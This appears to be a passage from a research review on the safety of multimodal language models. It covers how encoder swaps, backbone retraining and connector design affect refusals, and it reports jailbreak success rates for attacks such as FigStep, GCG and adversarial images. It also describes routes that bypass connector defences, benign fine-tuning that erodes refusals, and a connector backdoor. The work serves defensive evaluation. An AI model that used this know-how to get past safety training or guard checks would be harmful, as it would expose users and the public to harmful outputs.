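The table gives average results for LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder has 24 layers, before and after the repair that Bachu and colleagues propose. The classifier Llama Guard labeled answers as harmful or not. The last column gives accuracy on ordinary questions about images.

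| Layers used | Harmful answers, red-team requests | Harmful answers, AdvBench requests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 53.8% → 18.4% | 83.3% → 67.9% | 24.8% → 24.9% |
| 9–16 | 49.3% → 9.6% | 53.5% → 37.8% | 47.3% → 46.5% |
| 17–24 | 48.6% → 3.5% | 51.2% → 21.6% | 74.1% → 73.3% |

The last group includes the layer that LLaVA normally uses, so these averages don't measure the increase over normal operation. The high rates for the earliest layers also need some caution because Llama Guard counted some answers as unsafe even when they gave no usable help. With layer 7, for instance, LLaVA said it could make a bomb from household items but gave no instructions. The later layers are more worrying because the model could still answer most ordinary questions about images.

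The harmful content here was in the text, which the backbone could still read, but the unfamiliar soft tokens seem to have weakened its refusal. Blank images had a similar effect on some models. LLaVA's projector had no safety training, so a change on the encoder's side can evidently weaken the backbone's own refusals.

The repair, L-PPO, trains the backbone by reinforcement learning and freezes the encoder and projector. The backbone answers harmful requests while receiving vectors from the chosen layer, and each answer y to a request q earns

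r(q, y) − η · KL(new backbone, original backbone)

Here r is a score from a model trained on human preferences, KL measures how far the backbone's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones, and η sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Another rule limits the size of each update.

L-PPO greatly reduced harmful answers and barely affected accuracy, but even in the best group of layers, more than a fifth of the AdvBench answers were still harmful. In examples with layers 9 and 13, the repaired model replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking, which may not be a deliberate refusal. No later study appears to have tested the layer effect independently or on newer models.

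### A surviving defence or an outdated attack

Changing the encoder can make an old attack fail, because the attacker computed the adversarial images for the old encoder. It can also make the defence fail, because the connector's inputs have changed. Researchers who test with the old images may see only the first effect and wrongly conclude that the defence survived.

In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the model with ordinary CLIP had a captioning score of 126.5 on clean images and 123.1 on images made for AdvXL-H, with changes of up to 4/255. Images made for CLIP with the same limit cut the score to 3.0, because CLIP has no protection against such attacks. A developer who replaced AdvXL-H with CLIP and tested only the old images would wrongly conclude that the model was still robust. Old images also gave too favourable a result in Schlarmann and colleagues' experiments, even though the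 new encoder was more robust than the original. LLaVA with FARE scored 105.3 on images made for the original model and 40.9 on images made for it.

The same mistake is possible with a defended connector. The attack success rates below are invented to show how.

| Test | Ordinary connector | Defended connector | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old encoder, images made for it | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
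| New encoder, old images | 6% | 5% | 1 point |
| New encoder, new images | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

Tests with new images show that most of the protection is lost in the swap. Testing only the defended connector on the old images would miss this, because the result is 5% both before and after. An ordinary connector does almost as well on those images after the swap without any defence, so the unchanged 5% is not evidence that the defence survived.

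The new attack must also be strong enough, because a weak search, like the old images, could make a lost defence look intact. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 search steps to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, and found the attack much less successful with 500.

Old adversarial images are worth trying because they sometimes work, as the images made for FARE did on CLIP. A successful attack shows that the new system is vulnerable, but the developer learns little about the defence if the attack fails. Harmful photographs and FigStep's written requests are easier to reuse because nobody computed them for a particular encoder. The developer still needs to test harmless instructions in the same format, to rule out poor reading as the reason an attack failed.

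## Retraining the language model around the connector

A developer can keep the same encoder and train the existing backbone further, which is probably the most common change in practice. The old connector still fits, and the model usually still works. But the backbone may respond differently to the same soft tokens, and several studies have found that it refuses fewer harmful requests after further training, even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

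Building a vision-language model usually already involves retraining the language model. LLaVA-1.5 first trains the connector alone on captions, then trains it together with the language model on instructions. *VILA* (2023) supports training the language model because freezing it, although this protects its text abilities, allows only "shallow alignment" between images and text. The language model has usually had safety training before this stage, and *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) investigates whether harmless image data can weaken that safety training.

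### Adding vision to a safe language model

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, applied LLaVA-1.5's training recipe to Llama-2-Chat 7B, which has had extensive safety training. They first removed every training example that an automatic classifier flagged for unsafe text or images. The table gives attack success rates before and after adaptation, and for three remedies they tried.

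| Model | Text attacks | Image attacks | Safe questions refused | Accuracy on image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 10.4% | – | 68.0% | – |
| With vision added | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| Safety data mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| Safety training afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| Merged weights | 0.3% | 0.7% | – | 61.6% |

Text attacks succeeded more often as training went on. The model's general ability didn't suffer, since it averaged 51.4% on seven text benchmarks both before and after training. Part of the rise in successful attacks came from a loss of excessive caution, as the original model also refused most of the safe questions.

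This loss evidently does not require harmful training examples. The experiment has no unfiltered version for comparison, so it is unclear how much they would add. The 96.2% is high compared with other work. Lu and colleagues found that FigStep succeeded 36% of the time on undefended LLaVA-1.5, so the two groups may have counted harmful answers differently.

### Which layers changed

To locate the damage, Lee, Kim and colleagues gave harmful questions to the model before and after adaptation and compared the last token's vectors at each layer. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. Earlier work had linked layers 6 to 14 to refusal.

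They describe this as a change in the layers' weights, but they measured the layers' outputs. A layer's output can change even if its own weights don't, because earlier layers can change its input. Freezing some layers during training is a better test.

| Layers frozen | Text attacks | Image attacks | Accuracy on image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
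| 6–14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15–31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 was the only thing that helped. It prevented about a third of the rise in successful text attacks but did little against image attacks. Lee, Kim and colleagues suggest this is because the safety knowledge in these layers mostly concerns text.

### Safety training and merged weights

Mixing safety examples into the training data made image attacks much less successful but did little against text attacks. Safety training afterwards stopped nearly all attacks of both kinds, but the model then refused 73.2% of safe questions, and its accuracy on image questions fell by about a third.

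Nearly all of that fall came from one benchmark, MME, where the score dropped from 61.2% to 2.0%. MME's questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2% means the model almost never gave a usable answer, perhaps because it refused or ignored the required format. The model lost three to five points on the other two benchmarks.

For the merged model, Lee, Kim and colleagues trained one copy of the adapted model for safety and another on ordinary conversations about images, then averaged their weights:

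θ = 0.4 θ_safe + 0.6 θ_chat

The merged model was as safe as the first copy and much more useful. But one of the two copies must already have had safety training, so merging can't replace it. Merging also worked less well with Vicuna as the backbone. It cut refusals of safe questions from 92.8% to 31.1%, but accuracy on image questions was only 49.4%, compared with 61.1% before any safety training.

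A developer who merges a defended model with another may also average their connectors. This is reasonable when both come from the same original connector, as they did here, but it can fail badly otherwise. When Gröger and colleagues averaged two projectors trained from different random starting weights, the result could hardly caption images.

### Harmless recordings and audio models

In the LLaVA recipe, the connector and backbone change together, so it is hard to tell which one caused the loss of safety. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) isolated the backbone's effect in three models by freezing the audio encoders and adapting only the backbones. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to each layer's weights. Each recording therefore produced the same input to the backbone before and after training.

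Their main training set was 6,083 spoken factual questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed. They wanted to know whether harmless recordings that resemble harmful ones do more damage. For each harmless recording with vector bᵢ, they computed the distance to the nearest harmful one, hⱼ:

d(i) = minimum over j of [1 − cos(bᵢ, hⱼ)]

They then trained on the closest 25%, 50% or 75%. The vectors came either from the model's own encoder or from one of three reference encoders, which captured what the speaker said, how the recording sounded, or both. Examples with similar vectors can be about different topics. In one encoder's space, the polio question was closest to a request for hacking instructions.

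The table gives the share of 520 spoken harmful requests that obtained a harmful answer, after training on 25% of the recordings.

| Recordings chosen by | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.6% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Random choice | 5.4% | 13.9% | 5.2% |
| Model's own encoder | 58.1% | 14.8% | 30.1% |
| Meaning | 87.1% | 20.2% | 9.4% |
| Sound | 34.6% | 2.9% | 23.5% |
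| Meaning and sound | 33.1% | 21.4% | 30.1% |

Even random harmless recordings usually weakened safety, and similar ones often weakened it much more. General ability changed far less. On a spoken reasoning test, one version of each model with weakened safety scored between 5.3 points lower and 0.7 points higher than the original.

The 87.1% is an extreme case, though, and the size of the effect is hard to predict. The same Kimi-Audio model gave harmful answers to only 26.3% of the requests in a second collection, up from 14.2%. Widening the training set from the closest 25% of recordings to the closest 50% lowered the rate on the first collection to 27.5%, and adding café noise to the closest 25% lowered it to 1.0%.

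### The role of encoder and connector design

Roh and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to how each passes sound to its backbone. Audio Flamingo 3 has a two-layer projector, which they think discards much of the detail of how a voice sounds. That would explain why recordings chosen for similarity in sound did not harm it. Qwen2.5-Omni passes its encoder's output on with little change, so similarity in sound still matters. Kimi-Audio combines two encodings, one of which reduces speech to a limited set of codes that mostly preserve its content.

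The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni both have backbones based on Qwen2.5-7B, but the models differ in their earlier training and their retraining settings. Kimi-Audio, which degraded most, was trained for five passes, while Audio Flamingo 3 was trained for three at a tenth of the learning rate. A stronger test would attach different connectors to identical copies of one backbone and train every copy the same way.

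Training that passes through the connector can affect refusal very differently from training on the same words as text. Roh and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo 3 on recorded questions and, separately, on written transcripts of them. Training on the transcripts lowered the rate of harmful answers to spoken requests from 7.7% to 2.1%, while training on the recordings raised it to 20.2%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both kinds of training weakened safety, and the transcripts weakened it more.

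The researchers also measured how strongly each layer's vectors pointed along a refusal direction, the difference between the average vectors for requests the original model refused and those it answered. At layer 26 of Audio Flamingo 3, this measure fell on average from about 186 to 34 after training on the recordings. They conclude that the model still recognises harm but no longer acts on it. The better evidence for this is that a written instruction to refuse harmful requests cut harmful answers from 24.4% to zero in Audio Flamingo 3, and from 65.6% to zero in one version of Kimi-Audio. A frozen encoder doesn't prove it, because the backbone could have lost its ability to recognise harm in the same input.

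Training on the recordings farthest from harmful ones also helped in some cases. When distance was measured by meaning, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 became slightly safer than before training, but Qwen2.5-Omni still became less safe.

### Keeping the backbone frozen

A developer can avoid this kind of damage by training only the connector. For a request without an image or sound, the model's answer is

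y = L(q)

which involves neither the encoder E nor the connector C. If the weights of L haven't changed, every word has exactly the same probability as before, so the model keeps all its refusals of harmful text.

Iskandar and colleagues compared projector-only training with joint training on 3D objects, giving each method 16 hours on one GPU. Projector-only training was about twice as fast and gave better results on ModelNet40, a set of 3D shapes, with all three backbones. On a second set, Objaverse, two backbones did about equally well with either method, but Qwen3.5-4B scored nine points lower with projector-only training.

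Joint training, by contrast, sometimes ruined the backbone's text abilities. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 87.0% to 0.6%, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 72.5% to 10.4%. Llama trained at ten times the learning rate of the other two backbones, which may explain some of the drop. Qwen3.5-9B kept its maths score of 92.3%, but its instruction-following score fell from 83.6% to 67.8%.

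Lee, O'Neill and colleagues showed that training a connector for a frozen backbone also works with a very large model, GLM-5.2. But the images added little on tasks that require comparing several of them, where the model scored 39.6% with the images and 37.8% without. The connector had been trained only on single images, so the frozen backbone may not be the reason for the weak result.

Freezing the language model doesn't guarantee that it will refuse harmful images, because their soft tokens may not trigger the refusals it learned from text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* notes that multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the language model and get little safety training on other kinds of input. Neither Iskandar and colleagues nor Lee, O'Neill and colleagues tested refusals.

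A connector can change how a frozen backbone behaves, but the change may be easy to override. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues first trained their connectors on answers without written reasoning, which suppressed reasoning in the frozen Qwen3 models. When they turned on the reasoning switch in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model reasoned in only 26% of its answers on MMMU-Pro, but the 14-billion-parameter model did so in 81%. They argue that behaviour trained into a connector acts like an instruction in the prompt, which a stronger prompt can override, and that "any behavioral guarantee trained into the adapter is weak". This is a reasonable warning for connectors trained to cause refusals, although the evidence is about reasoning.

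### Studies that hold the connector fixed

Several studies keep the connector fixed, retrain the language model and measure safety, but none of them starts with a connector trained for safety. Roh and colleagues found that training on harmless data usually reduced safety. Training intended to improve safety can succeed, as Bachu and colleagues found with L-PPO.

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, trained LLaVA's language model on text alone, with the encoder and connector frozen. Their method makes harmful answers less likely and refusals of harmful requests more likely, and penalises changes in the answers to ordinary requests. On LLaVA-1.5, the success rate of attacks combining images and text fell from 75.7% to 7.5% for one set and from 37.5% to 1.8% for another. An ordinary connector can therefore pass on enough information for a retrained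 language model to resist many image attacks.

Text-only safety training doesn't always carry over to images. Lee, Kim and colleagues trained another model, Tulu-2-VL, on text answers ranked for safety. The success rate of text attacks fell from 64.7% to 40.9%, but that of image attacks fell only from 95.4% to 90.8%. The methods and attacks differ too much from those in the earlier experiment to tell why text-only training worked there but largely failed to protect Tulu-2-VL against image attacks.

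Some safety training changes the connector as well as the language model. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025), training on text updates only the backbone, but training on images and text also updates the projector. To keep a defended connector intact during such training, a developer would have to freeze it.

Yang and colleagues ran the closest test of a safety-related property that starts in the connector. They penalised the distance between soft tokens and text embeddings while training the projector, and the gap remained smaller after a second stage that also trained the language model. Across the ordinary models they examined, the gap's size after the first stage correlated at 0.93 with its size after the second. Further training therefore doesn't necessarily erase what a connector has learned. But the second stage trained the projector too,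 and they measured safety only afterwards because the models couldn't answer requests properly before then, so their results can't show how much protection survived.

### Effects on a defended connector

A connector learns to produce soft tokens that have a certain effect on one version of the backbone. To measure how changing that version affects ordinary performance, Iskandar and colleagues kept the projectors from their jointly trained models but restored the original backbones. With Llama, accuracy on one ModelNet40 test fell from 49.7% to 36.0%, and with Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on one Objaverse test fell from 75.2% to 49.1%. Some other scores hardly changed, and one rose slightly. The projectors still worked, but generally less well, even though the two versions of each backbone differed only by a LoRA update.

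For refusals, suppose the backbone refuses when some internal score r is greater than 1. A defended connector shifts a harmful image's soft tokens from z to z + Δ. If the shift is small, the score becomes approximately

r(z + Δ) ≈ r(z) + g · Δ

where g is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Say that r(z) is 0 and g · Δ is 1.5, so the model refuses. Further training could turn g by 60 degrees, which might halve the second term and leave a score of 0.75. Or it could leave g alone and lower r(z) to −1, for a score of 0.5. The model would comply in both cases, although the connector still supplied exactly the same soft tokens.

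Refitting the connector with harmful examples might correct either change, provided the language model can still refuse. Roh and colleagues' result with a written instruction suggests that a model can keep this ability even after it has mostly stopped refusing.

Retraining the backbone, like replacing it, is less likely to weaken defences that don't rely on it. If the developer trained only the backbone, ProEAT's projector would still cancel small disturbances, and a classifier that blocks harmful images directly would still block the same ones. But the usual LLaVA recipe also trains the projector, which could weaken a defence built into it.

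## Inputs that reach the model by another route

Even if a connector's defence survives a change of encoder or language model, it acts only on inputs that pass through the connector. Most multimodal models also accept inputs that bypass the connector, and an attacker can use whichever works best. The value of a connector defence therefore depends on how well the rest of the system resists attack.

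### The routes into a model

The table assumes that a developer has trained a defence into a model's image connector.

| Route | Passes the defended connector? |
|---|---|
| Image from the user, including any writing in it | Yes |
| Typed text | No |
| Sound or another input with its own connector | No |
| Sound or another input that shares the image connector | Yes |
| Image features added to later layers | Only if they use the same connector |
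| Image returned by a tool | Usually |
| Text returned by a tool | No |
| Image patches sent straight to the backbone | There is no separate connector |

Typed text is the most obvious gap, and attacks that use only text work about as well as attacks that add an image. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) gave 363 adversarial scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni, in English and Mexican Spanish. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with an image. Native speakers rated the answers, and an attack counted as successful if the rater saw any harm. The success rate was 26.0% for text alone and 24.4% with an image. In 211 of the 363 versions with an image, the harmful content was in the typed text and the image was harmless.

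Sound often has its own encoder and connector, which a defence in the image connector doesn't protect. Combining several kinds of input can also make a model less safe. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) reports lower safety scores for two kinds of input together than for one, and lower still for text, images and sound combined. Seven of the eleven models tested were most vulnerable to all three together.

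If several kinds of input share a connector, one defence might cover them all, but they also share the connector's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found that a backdoor planted in a shared connector using one kind of input could be activated by another. They also found that typed text bypasses the connector in ChatBridge, one model they tested.

Some models have no separate connector to defend. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes models that use lightweight embedding layers to turn image patches and words into vectors, then process both in a single backbone. Fuyu and EVE were early examples. A developer could train the patch layer for safety, but the backbone does most of the processing that an encoder would do, so the defence would probably have to be there too.

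### Image features added to later layers

In some models, one image enters the backbone at several depths. Qwen3-VL supplies the encoder's final features at the backbone's input and adds three sets of intermediate features to the outputs of its first three layers. Each of the four sets has its own projector. DeepStack, the original version of this design, uses one projector for both a view of the whole image at the input and more detailed crops at later layers. A single defended projector would therefore process all the image features in DeepStack, but only one of the four sets in Qwen3-VL.

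In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which features determine the answer. They changed one object in a photograph from red to blue, supplied the edited version only at the input or only at the later layers, and asked about the object's colour. In DeepStack, the edit changed 63% of answers when only the later layers received it and 5% when only the input did. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, it changed 65% to 74% of answers when supplied at the input and none when supplied at the later layers.

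The later features in Qwen3-VL can still change its answers. When Du and colleagues asked the larger model about the direction of stripes, conflicting later features switched 20% of answers if the input image was clear and 81% if it was slightly blurred. With the same blur and no conflict, the model answered every question correctly. A defended connector that suppresses fine detail, as ProEAT's may, could act like the blur and give the undefended features more influence. These experiments don't measure refusals, so this is only a possibility.

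A developer could remove this route by building the model without the later features, which would probably reduce its performance only slightly. In an experiment in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a model averaged 76.0 across benchmarks with the later features and 74.7 without them.

### Five attacks on LLaVA

Lu and colleagues compared several defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using three attacks through the wording of the request and two through images. The table gives attack success rates. The last two columns are the average and the highest of the five.

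| Defence | Logic (text) | Persuasion (text) | Template (text) | FigStep (image) | Query-relevant (image) | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.452 | 0.69 |
| Robust encoder | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.438 | 0.68 |
| PAT | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.346 | 0.64 |
| BlueSuffix | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.202 | 0.65 |
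| VLGuard | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.112 | 0.50 |
| ProEAT | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.054 | 0.18 |

PAT adds optimised text to the start of the prompt, BlueSuffix cleans the text and image before the model receives them, and VLGuard trains the model on safe and unsafe questions with suitable answers. The ProEAT row is for the full method, which trains both the backbone and the projector.

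The robust encoder barely changed how often text attacks succeeded, as expected of a defence that acts only on images. Logic attacks succeeded slightly more often than before, and template attacks slightly less often.

Lu and colleagues tested the version of ProEAT that trains only the projector on the two image attacks, where its rates were 0.04 and 0.16. If it left the text attacks at their original rates, its mean would be

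(0.64 + 0.25 + 0.69 + 0.04 + 0.16) / 5 = 0.356

and its highest rate would still be 0.69. Even a projector that stopped both image attacks completely would have a mean of 0.316 and the same highest rate. This is an estimate, but for text without an image it can't be far wrong, because the projector isn't used at all.

### Mean and highest attack success

The mean gives each attack equal weight, but an attacker who knows which attack works best can use it every time. That attacker succeeds 65% of the time against BlueSuffix, whose mean is 20.2%. PAT's mean is much higher, at 34.6%, but its highest rate is almost the same as BlueSuffix's.

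An attacker may also try several attacks on the same request. If the table's rates applied to one common set of requests, the share that at least one attack succeeded on would lie between the highest rate and the sum of all five rates:

highest rate ≤ success of trying all five ≤ sum of the rates

This gives 0.50 to 0.56 for VLGuard and 0.18 to 0.27 for ProEAT. For BlueSuffix, the lower limit is 0.65, but the rates add up to more than 1, so they set no upper limit. The exact value depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same requests or on different ones.

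The same pattern appears in mPLUG-Owl2. A robust encoder lowered its mean rate from 0.434 to 0.320, mostly by stopping FigStep, but its highest rate fell only from 0.69 to 0.63.

The highest rate is also an imperfect measure, because it covers only the attacks that researchers tried and one unusual result can change it. For example, another of Lu and colleagues' tables reports 0.27 for query-relevant images, which would replace 0.18 as ProEAT's highest rate. Lu and colleagues also tested versions of two text attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, that were adapted to the defence. Each succeeded 8% of the time on the complete model, down from 98% and 100% on the original, so the protection against text attacks isn't limited to the fixed attacks in the table.

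### When a tool returns an image

Some models call a tool while they reason, for example to crop or mark an image, and then continue with the image the tool returns. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined whether this makes a model easier to attack. They first gave each model a harmless visual task that required a tool call. After the tool returned its image, they asked one of 202 harmful questions from MM-SafetyBench, with its usual harmful image attached.

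The models were safer after a tool call. Across seven models, average attack success was 42.2% when the harmful question came first and 27.6% when it followed the tool call. The drop ranged from 7 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout to 23 for Gemma-3-12B.

To test whether the returned image caused this, Tian and colleagues replaced it and kept the rest of the exchange the same. The table gives the results for the largest Qwen3-VL model.

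| Before the harmful question | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.1% |
| Text-only version of an earlier task | 38.1% |
| Tool call with its ordinary image | 23.8% |
| Tool call, image replaced with a harmless one | 24.8% |
| Tool call, image replaced with an unsafe-looking one | 26.2% |
| Tool call, image replaced with white or noise | 25.7% |

The picture's content evidently made little difference. Five identical runs of a smaller Qwen3-VL model gave rates from 17.3% to 24.8%, so the differences between the returned images could easily be due to chance. The fall from 36.1% is larger than that variation, and every model showed a similar fall.

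The cause of the improvement is less clear. Neither a text-only exchange nor an image supplied without a tool call reproduced it. But the paper reports the same rates for both controls, 38.1% for the neutral version and 35.6% for the harmful one, so it is unclear whether they were separate experiments. Tian and colleagues conclude that calling the tool and receiving an image puts the model in a more cautious internal state.

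They found some support for this in Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding a safety direction learned from direct answers lowered attack success on direct questions from 36.6% to 23.8%, about as much as a tool call did. A direction learned after tool calls lowered it only to 34.5%. So a safety direction that works in one kind of exchange may do little in another, even within one model.

These results don't show that tool images are safe, because the harmful image always came from the user and the tool never returned anything designed to attack the model. Tian and colleagues warn about malicious tool outputs. An image from a tool would normally pass through the same encoder and connector as a user's image, so a connector defence might help, but it wouldn't help if the tool returned harmful instructions as text.

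### What a connector defence can still achieve

An obvious objection to defending the connector is that attackers can simply type their requests. The reply is that the defence only needs to remove the extra weakness that images create. Let t be the highest attack success rate through routes that bypass the connector, and i the highest rate through the connector. An attacker who can choose between them succeeds at the rate

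max(t, i)

Lowering i reduces the overall rate only while i is greater than t, and it cannot bring that rate below t.

The benefit can be large. In Liu, Shang and colleagues' experiment, adding a harmless image raised LLaVA-1.5's rate of unsafe replies by about 60 percentage points, and a connector that removed this effect would reverse the rise. But against the more sophisticated attacks in Lu and colleagues' comparison, the same model had t = 0.69 and i = 0.36, so such a connector wouldn't lower the overall rate. It would still stop people from getting a harmful answer just by attaching a picture, so they would need a text attack that works.

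Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that this goal is realistic. Their penalty on the distance between soft tokens and text reduced unsafe replies on its own. They report that combining it with existing defences made the models about as safe as text-only language models on all their benchmarks. Those defences included some outside the connector, so the result doesn't show that a connector alone can make a model that safe.

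Several conditions must hold for the reply to work:

- The backbone must resist typed attacks, in every language its users may choose. In Ford and colleagues' tests, text attacks on Qwen Omni succeeded 30.5% of the time in English and 36.4% in Spanish. *SafePTR* likewise notes that defences which rely on the language model's own safeguards remain vulnerable to attacks driven by text.
- All image features must pass through a defended connector, including any that enter at later layers.
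- Sound and other inputs must have defences of their own.

Better connector training also can't enable the projector in a LLaVA-type model to detect harm that arises only when image and text are combined, because the projector processes the image without the user's text. A photograph of a medicine bottle is harmless with a question about the correct dose, but not with a question about poisoning someone. The projector produces the same soft tokens in both cases, and only the backbone receives both those tokens and the question. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that signals that look harmless separately can cause harm together, and that a defence can't assume in advance which kind of input an attacker has used.

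### Defences in the backbone or on the output

A defence in the backbone can cover more routes, because text, images and sound all reach it and may partly rely on the same neurons for refusal. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5's backbone on text alone, attacks that combined images and text became much less successful. The rate of harmful answers to text requests outside the training set also fell from 16.2% to 6.0%.

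The choice of training data also matters. In the same study, training the backbone to refuse FigStep's images reduced the success rate of one set of image-and-text attacks only from 75.7% to 61.1%, and didn't help against a second set. Training it on a more varied collection lowered the two rates to 7.9% and 6.8%, although the second set came from the same family of attacks as the training data.

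A defence in the backbone doesn't necessarily cover every route. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* describes a method that changes how much weight the backbone gives to image tokens during inference. This may weaken an adversarial image, but it does nothing about a harmful request that arrives only as text.

A separate guard model can also check the inputs or the answer. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes guards that accept any combination of text, images, video and sound, and return a safety judgment, any rules broken and a written explanation. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained guards with three and seven billion parameters on 181,000 examples of the same four kinds of input (*GuardReasoner-Omni*). A guard that inspects images is a multimodal model, so an adversarial image might mislead it too.

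Checking the finished answer avoids much of this problem, because a harmful answer in plain text looks the same whichever route the attack took. The check also doesn't depend on any particular encoder's or backbone's vectors, so a developer can keep it after replacing either one, whereas safety training in the backbone is lost with the backbone. The check can still miss harmful answers or block harmless ones. If the model can use tools, the check also has to examine commands before they run, since the model's text may contain a refusal even when its command is harmful.
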